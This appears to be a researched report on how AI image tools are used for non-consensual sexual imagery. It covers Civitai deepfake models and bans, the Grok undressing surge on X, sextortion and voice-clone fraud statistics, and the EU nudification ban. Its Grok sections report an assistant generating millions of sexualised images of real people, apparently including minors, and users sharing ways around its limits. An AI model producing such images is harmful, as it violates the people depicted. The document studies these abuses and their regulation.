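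LoRA training works as well on a man's face as on a woman's, and a requester could type any name, so the technique does not explain why the targets were women. The base models are biased, though. When Wagner and Cetinic prompted the ten most popular ones on Civitai with only the word "woman", the pictures were mostly nudes, while "man" usually produced someone in professional clothes. This bias may deter a few people who want sexual images of men. But users built and chose the base models too, so the bias is partly a result of what they wanted.

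The same study found that the share of posted images rated unsafe for work rose from 41 percent in January 2023 to 80 percent in December 2024, although this category seems to include pictures of people in revealing clothes. One of the 30 most downloaded add-ons had "nudify" in its name and had been downloaded about 363,000 times.

### The bans and the payment companies

Sometime between 17 and 22 August 2024, Civitai banned bounties for models of real people. Users kept posting them, and some were still on the site when Ghosh and colleagues wrote up their study. Civitai continued to allow users to publish models of real people.

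In the same month a German company, Black Forest Labs, released Flux, an open image model that was of higher quality and easier to adapt. Uploads of celebrity models jumped and had reached almost 2,400 a month by December, when 44 percent of new Flux LoRAs on Civitai were of real people. The ban on requests evidently did little to reduce the number of models made, which is unsurprising because few had started as bounties. The jump also supports the technical explanation for abuse, because interest in famous women is unlikely to have surged that August and a better tool had just become available.

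The larger rule changes followed pressure from payment companies. In April 2025, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*, the site banned several kinds of extreme content, stopped users earning money from content showing real people and made that content harder to find. It still lost its card processor. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that from 23 May users would no longer be able to buy Buzz or start memberships by credit card.

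On 22 May the site announced that it would remove every model and image of a real person, including harmless portraits and fan art of film characters. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) called this "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said it had to be finished that week. It also cited the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump had signed a few days earlier, and the European Union's AI Act.

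The payment companies' condition better explains how far the ban went. The American law concerns the publication of intimate images, and the European one mainly requires companies to make synthetic media identifiable. Neither required Civitai to delete a clothed portrait of an actor. A blanket rule is also easier to enforce than a judgement about each model, so convenience may have played a part. Press criticism alone had not led to such a ban, although 404 Media had been reporting on the site's role in non-consensual pornography since 2023.

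The payment companies had this influence because card payments funded the whole site. Bounties of every kind had totaled only about $27,300 in 15 months, so the income from requests for real people was too small to be worth defending. Another model-sharing site, under the same pressure, "temporarily" restricted pornographic models and models of celebrities, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. Civitai later regained card payments through Stripe, on a separate version of its site, and credited its investment in moderation.

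### What happened to the models

On 27 May 2025 the Oxford team added a note to its press release, *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), saying that all 35,000 models in the study would disappear from Civitai once the site had carried out its ban on content depicting real people. Maiberg (2025), in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, expected the ban to significantly hamper the production of non-consensual AI pornography, at least for a time.

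Users had already begun saving copies. They organised on the chat service Discord in early May, when it became clear that payment companies were forcing changes, and worked faster after the announcement, which gave uploaders a short period before removal. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that they had moved more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, a much larger site for AI models of all kinds. That is about one in seven of the models counted at the end of 2024. Before the ban, Hawkins and colleagues had found fewer than 200 models of real people on Hugging Face, although they searched for only two families of image model and skipped those with few downloads.

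Hugging Face's rules already prohibited content published without the consent of the people shown, but the company relied heavily on users to report violations. The problem persisted a year later. *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* (Moon, 2026) describes an investigation that found most of the site's models would generate non-consensual deepfakes. This can only refer to the models the researchers examined, since Hugging Face hosts more than a million models and most of them don't generate images.

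Wang and colleagues made the broadest measurement since the ban. They searched eight model-sharing sites, including Civitai and Hugging Face, for image models that openly advertised a harmful use. By the end of May 2026 they had found 23,947, of which 935 offered the likeness of a real person. The 935 is a minimum for openly labelled models and can't be compared directly with the 2024 figure of 34,439. The search used 99 keywords taken from the sites' own rules, about ten for each type of harm, and could miss a file named only after an actress. It also counted versions and copies separately. The number of models of real people that remained on these sites is unknown.

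Their evidence on copying is stronger, though it covers all harmful models and not just those of real people. Civitai tightened its rules on 23 April 2025. The next day, large numbers of Civitai models appeared on an archive site that publishes no content policy. That day accounted for nearly four-fifths of the harmful models from April that Wang and colleagues found on the archive. Of the 8,318 harmful models they found there in total, 997 had been banned from Civitai but were still available. The number of new harmful models on Civitai barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May, although the ban on real people came too late in May to have much effect on that figure.

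Just 424 accounts uploaded the 3,820 model files on Hugging Face that the archive relied on.

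## Grok: the same demand on a general-purpose assistant

People who used MrDeepFakes, nudification sites or LoRAs from Civitai had sought out specialised tools. Grok is a general-purpose chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, which also owns the social network X. Grok has its own account on X, and any user can mention it in a reply and get a public answer. In the last days of 2025, X users began asking it in huge numbers to undress people in posted photos.

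### How the requests spread

Ding and colleagues cite a report of the practice from May 2025, before the surge. In August xAI added a "Spicy Mode", which let people make adult images, including full nudity, on Grok's own website. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) describes requests to the X account such as "put her in a bikini" growing through December. Around 29 December, Musk announced a feature that let users edit any picture on X with one click, so someone who wanted a fake nude of a stranger no longer had to save her photo or find a seller.

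On 31 December, Musk shared a picture made by Grok of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok had posted 311,762 images in the previous nine days. In the nine days from 31 December it posted more than 4.4 million, about 14 times as many.

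The one-click feature was only two days old by then, so the two causes are hard to separate. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) gives a total of 4.6 million images for the 11 days from 29 December. Subtracting one total from the other leaves very roughly 100,000 images a day on 29 and 30 December, compared with about 16,000 a day in the week before and 490,000 a day afterwards. These figures suggest that the feature raised output several-fold and that publicity then raised it several-fold again, but both totals are rounded and come from separate analyses, so the size of each increase could be well off.

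*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok's account between 25 December and 1 January. About 95 percent were replies, and in 97.5 percent of those the person calling on Grok had not written the original post. Users therefore usually called on Grok beneath someone else's post. The figures don't measure consent, because many of these posts asked ordinary questions and about a quarter or more asked for an image. In the requests for images, "her", "remove" and "bikini" were among the most common words.

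The result then appeared where the woman and her followers would see it. Everyone else in the thread could also see what Grok would make and how to ask for it, whereas customers of a nudification site never see each other's orders.

### xAI's restrictions

The first response was a warning from Musk, who wrote on 3 January that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who upload it. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that Grok's account had also posted that "we've identified lapses in safeguards", but text from a chatbot's account is weak evidence of what the company was doing.

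On 8 or 9 January, depending on the time zone, X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users. The number of images fell sharply. AI Forensics found that verified users made 22 percent of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. But Ding and colleagues point out that one model can have several interfaces, and free users could still use the model through Grok's website and mobile app.

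According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, X added a second restriction on 14 January, barring all users, paying or not, from using the Grok account to edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing. X promised to block newly generated pictures of real people in such clothing only where those pictures are illegal.

AI Forensics found that about half of the images in its sample from the last week of December showed people in minimal clothing, and that the share was below 10 percent by 13 and 14 January. The drop came no later than the announcement, so either xAI had already changed something or the remaining paying users were asking for different things. A week later, Conger and colleagues found that the account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

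The restrictions did not cover the website. AI Forensics examined about 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that most of the content showed nudity or sexual activity, including deepfakes of politicians and images of people who appeared to be minors. These conversations show what Grok could make on request, but not how many people asked for it.

Evidence from later in the year is mixed. In June, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) described a Wired investigation that found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American elected official still accessible on Grok's website. This was a failure to remove images, some of which may have been old. In September, Hutchinson's *X continues to host CSAM content* (2026) reported a Canadian Centre for Child Protection finding that Grok was still generating banned content.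 But PCWPlus' *Bármit is mond Elon Musk* interpreted the same findings as showing that X had reined in Grok and was failing to control what users upload.

### Where the 3 million figure comes from

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Musk once sued over its research on X, drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million. It labelled them with an AI model, which Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026) identifies as GPT-4.1-mini. The model classed 12,995 (65 percent) as sexualised, which scales up to 3,002,712 across the full set. Researchers then manually checked the sexualised images that seemed to show children and confirmed that 101 did, which scales up to 23,338.

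"Sexualised" here means a photorealistic picture of a person in a sexual position or situation, in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or with sexual fluids. A picture of a woman in an ordinary bikini counts. The researchers did not see the prompts or the original photos, so they could not tell how many images Grok had made from scratch, how many of the originals were already sexualised or how many of the people shown had agreed. The estimate therefore does not establish that there were "millions of nonconsensual" images, as Harrison Dupré (2026) describes them in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*.

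The group's page gives a single accuracy score for the error, but its counts can be used to calculate a range. Random sampling adds very little uncertainty to the larger figure, with a 95 percent interval of about 2.97 to 3.03 million. The estimate for children rests on 101 images, and its interval is about 19,000 to 28,000.

Errors by the labelling model matter more. The group reports an F1 score of 95 percent. F1 combines precision P (the share of flagged images that really are sexualised) and recall R (the share of sexualised images that the model flags):

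F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The true number of sexualised images is the number flagged, multiplied by precision and divided by recall. If both are 95 percent, the errors cancel and 3 million is right. But an F1 of 95 percent is also possible with perfect precision and a recall of about 90 percent, or the reverse, so the total could be anywhere from 2.7 to 3.3 million. That range is about ten times as wide as the range from sampling error.

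The figure for children has a different weakness, which is that any image the software missed went uncounted. Few of the 101 should be wrong, because people checked every image the software picked out. Bouchaud found only 30 images of girls and young women in minimal clothing among 20,000 from a slightly earlier period, which would scale up to about 7,000, but that count left out boys and sexual poses in ordinary clothes. The 23,000 is a central estimate for a category that includes children in swimwear, so it is not a count of illegal images. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, misreports it as "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material.

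The center did not publish a breakdown by sex. The two other counts did include one:

| Who counted | Period | Images examined | What they counted | Share of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 | People in minimal clothing | 53%, of which 81% showed women |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% |

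Bouchaud's figures imply that about 43 percent of all images showed women in minimal clothing, close to the 41 percent that Conger and colleagues found with different software. Applying these shares to 4.4 million images gives between 1.8 and 1.9 million images of women in minimal clothing. That is the safest figure for women, and it is still about 40 times the number of videos MrDeepFakes held in 2023.

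### What other assistants allowed

xAI was not the only company whose assistant would do this. Ding and colleagues cite a WIRED report that people had used ChatGPT and Gemini to reduce women in photos to bikinis. Those assistants return the picture in a private chat, so outsiders can't count how often it happened. Part of the contrast with Grok is therefore a difference in what researchers could see.

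A better comparison is between Grok in December and Grok two weeks later, when the share of its images showing people in minimal clothing had fallen from half to under a tenth. Demand from X users can't have changed much in that time. The drop, like the gap between DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion in 2022, suggests that the company's choices determined how much of the demand resulted in images. The paywall had also changed who was making requests, so the safeguards can't account for the whole drop.

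X blames users. In a November 2026 statement quoted by Harrison Dupré, it said that the people responsible had broken its terms and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". Ding and colleagues do mention a Telegram channel where thousands of users shared ways around Grok's limits. But according to AI Forensics, users didn't need workarounds during the December surge, because simple and direct requests were enough.

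xAI also had reason to expect the problem. It had signed a voluntary European code that commits companies to identify risks from non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material. Vergnolle cites reports, based on internal documents, that the team responsible for preventing major harms from Grok had two or three members for most of 2025. None of the three annual risk reports that X has filed under the Digital Services Act, which makes very large platforms assess and reduce the risks they create, assessed Grok. One of them classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk.

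### Investigations and lawsuits

French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January. By 12 January, the British communications regulator Ofcom had also opened one, and Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok. California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10 percent of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Ofcom's public warning to X in October was about hate and terrorist material, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

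The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act. It had reached no decision when Vergnolle wrote on 3 December 2026, the week an EU ban on nudification tools took effect. Apple acted more informally, threatening to remove Grok from the App Store, according to an April report by NBC News.

The lawsuits dispute who is responsible for a picture that a user requests and a company's model makes. In July, xAI sued a South Carolina man whom it accuses of using Grok to generate child sexual abuse material. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, notes that the company was already facing suits arguing that xAI is responsible. Three teenagers in Tennessee have sued the company, and one says abusers used her yearbook and homecoming photos. Robins-Early (2026), in *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk’s AI chatbot used photos*,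 reports another suit, in which a woman says Grok made new illegal images from photos of her. Musk denies knowing of any naked images of minors made by Grok.

On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI. According to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026), the states argue that Musk's companies harmed consumers by avoiding safeguards when they designed and launched Grok. Virginia alleges that SpaceX saw "a market opportunity for more profits" in letting users make such images. If that is true, xAI was serving a demand it knew about, much as the nudification sites do. No court has yet tested these allegations. In its stock-market filing, SpaceX put the legal risk at more than €460 million, according to Clubic.

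### Did the demand already exist?

xAI did not sell Grok as a nudification tool, and yet within days of the one-click feature users were making hundreds of thousands of sexualised images a day. The obvious inference is that they already wanted such images and had been waiting for an easy way to get them. The requests from May 2025 onwards support this, because they came before the feature and before Musk's picture. X users had also seen plenty of advertising for undressing tools. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, describes a post there that asked readers whether they had ever wanted to see a neighbour or a female acquaintance naked.

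Grok could also have produced the 4.4 million images without many new users. Even if a different person had requested each image, those people would make up less than 1 percent of X's more than 500 million users. In the 2023 survey of ten countries, 1.0 percent of adults already said they had made deepfake pornography.

The argument against the inference is that a free button and a public craze can create demand that did not exist before. Bouchaud's figures on men are the best evidence for this. People appeared in 94 percent of the images, and 74 percent of those images showed women. If the rest showed men, about 60 percent of the pictures of women and 40 percent of the pictures of men involved minimal clothing. Nudification sites are far more skewed towards women. Many of the pictures of men were probably part of a joke that Musk had helped to popularise by posting an image of himself in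 a bikini, and people who joined in for the joke may never have looked for a nudification tool.

Activity after the restrictions also suggests that much of the demand was weak. Cui and colleagues counted about 410 requests a day on 4chan's request board from 27 January, whereas Grok had averaged roughly 270,000 sexualised images a day over the 11 days from 29 December. Only a tiny fraction of that activity can have moved to the board, although more may have moved to nudification sites or to Grok's own website, where free users could still make such images in private.

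Existing demand probably explains why people started using the feature on women so quickly, and ease of use and imitation explain most of the volume. X's logs could settle how many people were new to this by showing whether the accounts that made these requests in January had done so before 29 December, and whether they tried again after the block. The Commission has ordered X to preserve its internal data on Grok, but only until the end of 2026.

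## Sextortion and impersonation fraud: when the motive is money

In the cases so far, most people who used Grok, nudification sites or Civitai wanted a picture of a woman. If that demand explains why women were the usual targets, misuse for money should have different victims. Financial sextortion is a good test because it also involves sexual images, but the offender uses them only to get paid. Fraud with cloned voices or faces is a second test, since it uses similar technology but usually has no sexual element.

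### How financial sextortion works

Sextortion means threatening to expose sexual images of someone unless they do what the offender wants. In financial sextortion, the offender wants money. *Trends in Financial Sextortion* (2024) describes the usual pattern in reports about children. It is by Thorn, an American non-profit that builds child-protection technology, and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects American reports of online child sexual exploitation. The offender typically approaches a boy online, posing as an attractive girl of about his age, and offers to swap nude pictures. Once the boy sends one, the offender threatens to show it to his family, friends and followers unless he pays.

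Offenders seem to work from scripts. Thorn and NCMEC found the same threats, word for word, in four or more reports, and 38 percent of the reports with chat logs included claims that exposure would ruin the victim's life. Some offenders set deadlines or insisted on constant replies, which left the victim no time to ask anyone for help. Few reports covered what happened to the victim afterwards, but in at least 31 percent of those that did, the victim had paid, and about a quarter of those who paid then faced new demands.

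Most offenders appear to be organised groups abroad. Thorn and NCMEC trace most of them to Nigeria and Côte d'Ivoire, while Mortimer's *Revenge Porn Helpline Annual Report 2025* names the Philippines and Nigeria. Thorn and NCMEC's finding is slightly circular, because they counted reports with vague demands as probably financial if they had a link to Nigeria or Côte d'Ivoire. But 348 of the 556 weekly reports they counted as financial contained an explicit demand for money.

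### Boys and men as victims

NCMEC received more than 50,000 reports of financial sextortion in 2025, up from more than 36,000 in 2024 (NCMEC, 2026). NCMEC knows of at least three dozen American teenage boys who killed themselves after becoming victims. Some of the growth may reflect better reporting, since a 2024 law required platforms to report the wider category that includes sextortion (NCMEC, *2025 CyberTipline Report*). Among adults, the Revenge Porn Helpline's cases fell by 9 percent over the same period.

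In the American data to 2023, 90 percent of the victims whose age and sex NCMEC knew were boys aged 14 to 17. Australia's online safety regulator received more than 3,300 sextortion reports in 2025. Men and boys made 86 percent of them, and men aged 18 to 24 made nearly half, according to The Daily Aus' *Men made 86% of sextortion reports to eSafety in 2025* (2026).

Two British organisations count both sextortion and other sexual images. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that gets child sexual abuse images taken off the internet, publishes the figures for children in *Sexually Coerced Extortion* and *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). Mortimer gives the figures for adults.

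| Source | What it counted in 2025 | Main group |
|---|---|---|
| IWF | Sextortion reports | 98% boys aged 14 to 17 |
| IWF | Illegal AI-generated images | 97% girls |
| Mortimer | Adults seeking help with financial sextortion | 94% men |
| Mortimer | Images the helpline reported for removal | 98.9% women |

The IWF's two figures are only loosely comparable because most of its sextortion reports come from victims, while few of the girls in AI-generated images are likely to have contacted it. The helpline's figures make a better comparison because both come from people who asked it for help. However, the 98.9 percent is a share of images, and the helpline reported about 11 images for each woman. Going by the percentages in Mortimer's report, about 570 women and 190 men said that someone had shared their images, so women were roughly three in four of these victims. The contrast with sextortion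 is smaller on this measure but still very large.

The offenders also differ by the victim's gender. Among the helpline's male clients, criminal gangs made up 79 percent of perpetrators and current or former partners 9 percent. Among its female clients, gangs made up 7 percent and current or former partners 53 percent.

Sextortion methods stayed similar over time, but offenders' demands changed. Thorn and NCMEC cite an analysis of reports from 2013 to 2016, 78 percent of which involved girls. In that analysis, 78 percent of offenders wanted more sexual images and 7 percent wanted money. By 2022 and 2023, most reports concerned money, and most victims were boys.

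Some of this reversal comes from differences in reporting. Thorn and NCMEC warn that their newer data may undercount sextortion for images or sex, since victims who know the offender may go to the local police instead. But missing reports about girls can't explain a new wave of reports from boys. The IWF still sees offenders who demand more explicit images from teenage girls without obviously asking for money, although some later sell the images. The reports from boys and men fit Umbach and colleagues' suggestion that sextortion explains some of the male targets in their surveys.

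### What an offender earns

A simple formula shows why the victims change with the motive. Suppose an offender contacts N people, a share s of them pay, each pays p on average, and the work costs C, mostly in time. The offender's return is

return = N × s × p − C

The following numbers are invented for illustration. An offender messages 1,000 people, 2 percent pay $150 each, and the work takes 100 hours that the offender values at $5 each:

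1,000 × 0.02 × $150 − $500 = $2,500

That is $25 an hour. If persuading the same victims took three times as long, the cost would rise to $1,500 and the return would fall to $1,500 over 300 hours, or $5 an hour. If only 0.2 percent paid, the offender would lose $200.

An offender who wants money therefore does best with people who respond and pay quickly. A target's identity matters only through its effect on s, p and C, so if one boy blocks the account, the next boy on the list is just as good. Someone who wants a fake nude of a former girlfriend, or who wants to humiliate a particular colleague, can't switch targets this way, because a picture of someone else is worth little or nothing to him.

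The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's internet crime centre, allows a partial check. The FBI received more than 75,000 complaints about sextortion in 2025. Dividing the reported losses by the number of complaints in each age group gives:

| Age | Complaints | Average reported loss |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 11,316 | $115 |
| 20 to 29 | 22,061 | $330 |
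| 30 to 39 | 11,855 | $680 |
| 40 to 49 | 7,791 | $835 |
| 50 to 59 | 5,139 | $1,204 |
| 60 and over | 6,121 | $2,433 |

People under 30 made just over half of the complaints that gave an age, but older victims lost far more money, so offenders who cared only about the size of each payment would concentrate on older people. To make as much from teenagers for the same effort, an offender would have to threaten about 21 of them in the time it takes to threaten one person over 60. That may be realistic if a teenage boy sends a picture within an hour and an older man needs weeks of conversation.

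But the averages include people who paid nothing, and older people may mainly report large losses. The FBI does not break these complaints down by sex, and none of these organisations measured how many of the people offenders contact send a picture or pay. The idea that boys and young men respond faster than women is therefore an inference from who becomes a victim.

### How often the images are fake

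Only 31 percent of the reports Thorn and NCMEC studied explained how the offender got the images. In 82 percent of these, the offender and the child had swapped pictures or the offender had offered to. In 11 percent, the child said the images were fake, but in most of those cases the offender had used no AI and had only paired an ordinary photo of the child with a faceless nude of somebody else. AI and ordinary photo editing together therefore account for less than 5.5 percent of the reports that explained the source. The true share may be even lower, because a child may find it less embarrassing to say that a picture is fake. But the data end in August 2023, when nudification tools were harder to find than they are now.

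More recent figures are harder to interpret. In 2025, 1,764 of the 89,129 extortion complaints to the FBI mentioned AI, or 2 percent, but the total covers extortion of every kind. The British service Report Remove, which the IWF runs with the helpline Childline, lets children report sexual images of themselves. IWF's *Analysis of Report Remove* counts 1,175 reports in 2025 that led to action. In 221 of them, or 19 percent, the child believed that at least some of the images were fake, according to IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026). Another 268 such reports followed in the first half of 2026.

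The IWF doesn't say how many of those reports involved extortion, and the category also covers ordinary editing and images made by classmates. CameraForensics' *What is online child sexual extortion (‘sextortion’)?* (2026) cites a warning from Britain's National Crime Agency that the use of AI-made images has increased substantially, but doesn't give the share of cases that involve them. An increase is plausible, but nobody has measured how many financial sextortion cases now depend on AI.

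The formula helps explain why offenders managed without AI and why that could change. Suppose that, in the invented example, 50 of the 1,000 people sent a real picture and 20 of them paid. An offender with fakes could threaten all 1,000 without persuading anyone to send a picture. Fewer than 20 might pay, since some victims would call the bluff. But if software cut the work from 100 hours to 10, two payments of $150 would bring in the same $25 an hour. The victims could include women and girls who would never have sent a nude to a stranger.

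### Cloned voices and faces

In impersonation fraud, the offender pretends to be someone the victim trusts, such as a boss, a relative or a famous investor. The FBI counted 22,364 complaints in 2025 that involved AI in some way, with losses of $893 million, about 4 percent of the $20.9 billion lost across all complaints. The FBI did not record AI involvement in 2023 or 2024 and has not yet published a total for 2026, so the 2025 figure can't be compared with another year's.

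Only part of the $893 million comes from cloned voices or faces. Investment fraud accounts for $632 million, and the FBI describes two uses of AI in it: chatbots that hold thousands of conversations at once, and fake videos of celebrities or executives endorsing a scheme. The FBI does not say how much of the money comes from each.

Losses are much smaller in the crimes where an offender is most likely to copy a particular person's voice. Businesses lost over $30 million to AI-related "business email compromise", in which someone posing as a manager or supplier asks for a payment. Some of that money went to people who used AI only to write emails. "Distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble, cost victims over $5 million. On these figures, losses to cloned voices and faces could be anywhere from a few million dollars to several hundred million.

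The victims of impersonation fraud are people with access to money, and most are well past their teens. In the FBI's figures for business email compromise, which cover cases with and without AI, people under 30 made 7 percent of the complaints that gave an age, compared with just over half for sextortion. Many of those aged 30 and over probably had the authority to approve a transfer. Distress scams often target grandparents. People aged 60 and over made 14 percent of all AI-related complaints but suffered 39 percent of the losses.

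AI appears in only a small share of complaints for each type of fraud:

| Type of fraud | Complaints | Complaints that mention AI |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | 72,984 | 4,356 (6.0%) |
| Romance and other false relationships | 23,159 | 626 (2.7%) |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 (0.5%) |

The FBI thinks that many victims don't realise AI was involved, so the true shares are probably higher. Some cases are also wrongly counted as involving AI. A father who hears a stranger crying on a bad line may later decide that someone cloned his daughter's voice, and an investor may mention AI because the fraudster claimed to use it for trading.

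Individual cases show that the technique can work but not how common it is. In 2019 a British energy company sent €220,000 to fraudsters after a call that seemed to come from the head of its German parent company, and its insurer blamed voice-cloning software. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of senior colleagues.

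### What was built for each market

The energy company lost its money in the same year that DeepNude went on sale, so criminals could use AI for impersonation about as early as consumers could buy a nudification app. But DeepNude was a finished, single-purpose product that anyone could buy for $50. The fraudsters mainly use scripts, fake profiles and bulk messages, along with chatbots and voice-cloning software that have many legitimate uses.

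Financial sextortion became a mass crime at the beginning of 2022, with offenders mainly using real pictures. Stable Diffusion didn't come out until that August, so better image generators can't have caused the rise. Offenders didn't need them, because victims supplied the pictures and the same threats worked repeatedly.

The two kinds of customer also need different things. A man who wants a nude of a colleague and has no real one can only get a fake. Many such men want one picture and don't want to learn complicated software, so a simple consumer product suits them. A fraud gang works full time and can spread the effort of learning a general tool over thousands of victims. It also has older methods that still pay well. Businesses lost $3.05 billion to business email compromise in 2025, and only 1 percent of those losses came from complaints that mentioned AI.

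Part of this contrast may arise because researchers can more easily see nudification sites, which advertise to the public, than fraud tools, which criminals have good reason to trade in private. The IWF does find sextortion guides online, though it describes them mainly as instructions for forcing children to make sexual material.

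## The EU ban and other attempts to remove the tools

On 2 December 2026, the European Union (EU) began to ban nudification tools in all its member countries. If every such tool vanished, financial sextortion would continue much as before, because most offenders threaten victims with real pictures. But the consumer trade depends on the tools, since most of its customers probably couldn't make the images themselves.

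### What the ban covers

The ban became law through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package that mostly relaxes rules in the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. It postpones the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. Euronews (2026) quotes Michael McNamara, who helped lead the work in the European Parliament, as saying that people perceived a gap in the law on deepfakes and saw the package as a chance to fill it. Parliament and the national governments agreed on the text in May and adopted it on 8 July, six months after the surge of Grok images. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which left companies about four months to prepare.

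The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds two points to Article 5(1), the AI Act's list of banned practices:

- Point (ba) bans selling, launching or using an AI system that makes realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent.
- Point (bb) does the same for child sexual abuse material. It doesn't require an identifiable victim, and INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) notes that such material need not start from a photo of a real child. National law can make exceptions, for example for police work or for testing a system's safeguards.

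"Intimate parts" means the genitals, pubic area and anus, and exposed buttocks or female breasts. Point (ba) therefore does not prohibit a realistic picture of a woman in a bikini, even if she did not consent to it. The ban would probably not have covered most of the pictures that people asked Grok for in January.

The ban applies to providers, who put a system on the market, and deployers, who use one. It covers providers wherever they are based, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A provider breaks the law if the system is intended to make the banned material, or if people can foreseeably and repeatedly make it without significant technical changes and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. A deployer breaks the law only by using a system for the purpose of making such material.

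The typical customer of a nudification site is probably neither a provider nor a deployer under the AI Act. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional reasons, so a man who makes a nude image from a colleague's photo at home is subject to national criminal law instead.

### How good a safeguard has to be

The articles don't define "reasonable" or "adequate", though the law's preamble gives a little guidance. It lists possible measures, such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, and acting on reports of abuse. Under the preamble, measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood that the system makes it. Providers also have to account for users who get around the safeguards without much technical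 work.

Nobody has said how much reduction is sufficient, so the point is still open to argument. Suppose a large assistant blocks 99 percent of 200,000 abusive requests a day and a small website blocks 90 percent of 100. The assistant has the better filter, but it produces 2,000 images a day and the website produces ten. The preamble refers to likelihood, which suggests that the rate of failure matters more than the number of victims. The Commission is taking comments on its draft guidelines for the two bans until 8 January 2027, so the bans began to apply before the guidance was final.

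The standard is clearer for a site that sells undressing as its main service. The preamble expects such systems to have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown, so it isn't enough for the operator to say that the service is only for people who consent. A checkbox doesn't show that the woman in the photo consented, because the customer is the one who ticks it.

### Nine of the ten biggest sites

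On the day the ban took effect, news outlets reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still online. These reports seem to rest on one piece of research rather than several independent checks. *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) attributes the finding to research that Green members of the European Parliament (MEPs) commissioned, with analysis by the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation. A press release from Austria's Green party (Grüne, 2026) credits both Agora and the publication Indicator. Indicator's own article, *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026), gives the fullest account of the method. Its co-author, Benjamin Shultz, also co-wrote a recent Agora policy brief on deepfakes of MEPs.

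On the morning of 2 December, people in Germany and Italy could open nine of the ten most-visited sites. The tenth was governed by Estonian law, according to NewsIreland.EU. It may have closed because its operator had a legal tie to an EU country, but one site is too few to establish this.

The check is good evidence that the ban had not yet removed the tools, but it provides little evidence about whether the ban will work, because authorities had had no time to order anybody to close. To find out whether the sites broke the law, Mantzarlis and Shultz uploaded a photorealistic picture of a woman who doesn't exist to ten sites. None refused it because of its content, eight started undressing the woman without payment, and six showed a nude for free. This doesn't prove a breach of point (ba), which protects only identifiable real people. Mantzarlis and Shultz chose an invented woman to avoid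 abusing a real one, and they suggest that regulators will need either full access to how the sites process photos or a legal way to test them with real photos that people have donated for the purpose.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover. Large companies face the higher of the two, while small and medium-sized firms face the lower (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Most sellers of nudification tools are presumably small firms. If the 85 sites that Lakatos reviewed in 2025 shared the highest revenue estimate of $36 million equally, each would take in about $424,000 a year and face a maximum fine of about $30,000. A seller might treat a fine of that size as a cost of doing business. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €700 million. The fines should therefore worry the owners of general-purpose assistants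 much more than the operators of dedicated sites, who have more to fear from an order to withdraw the product.

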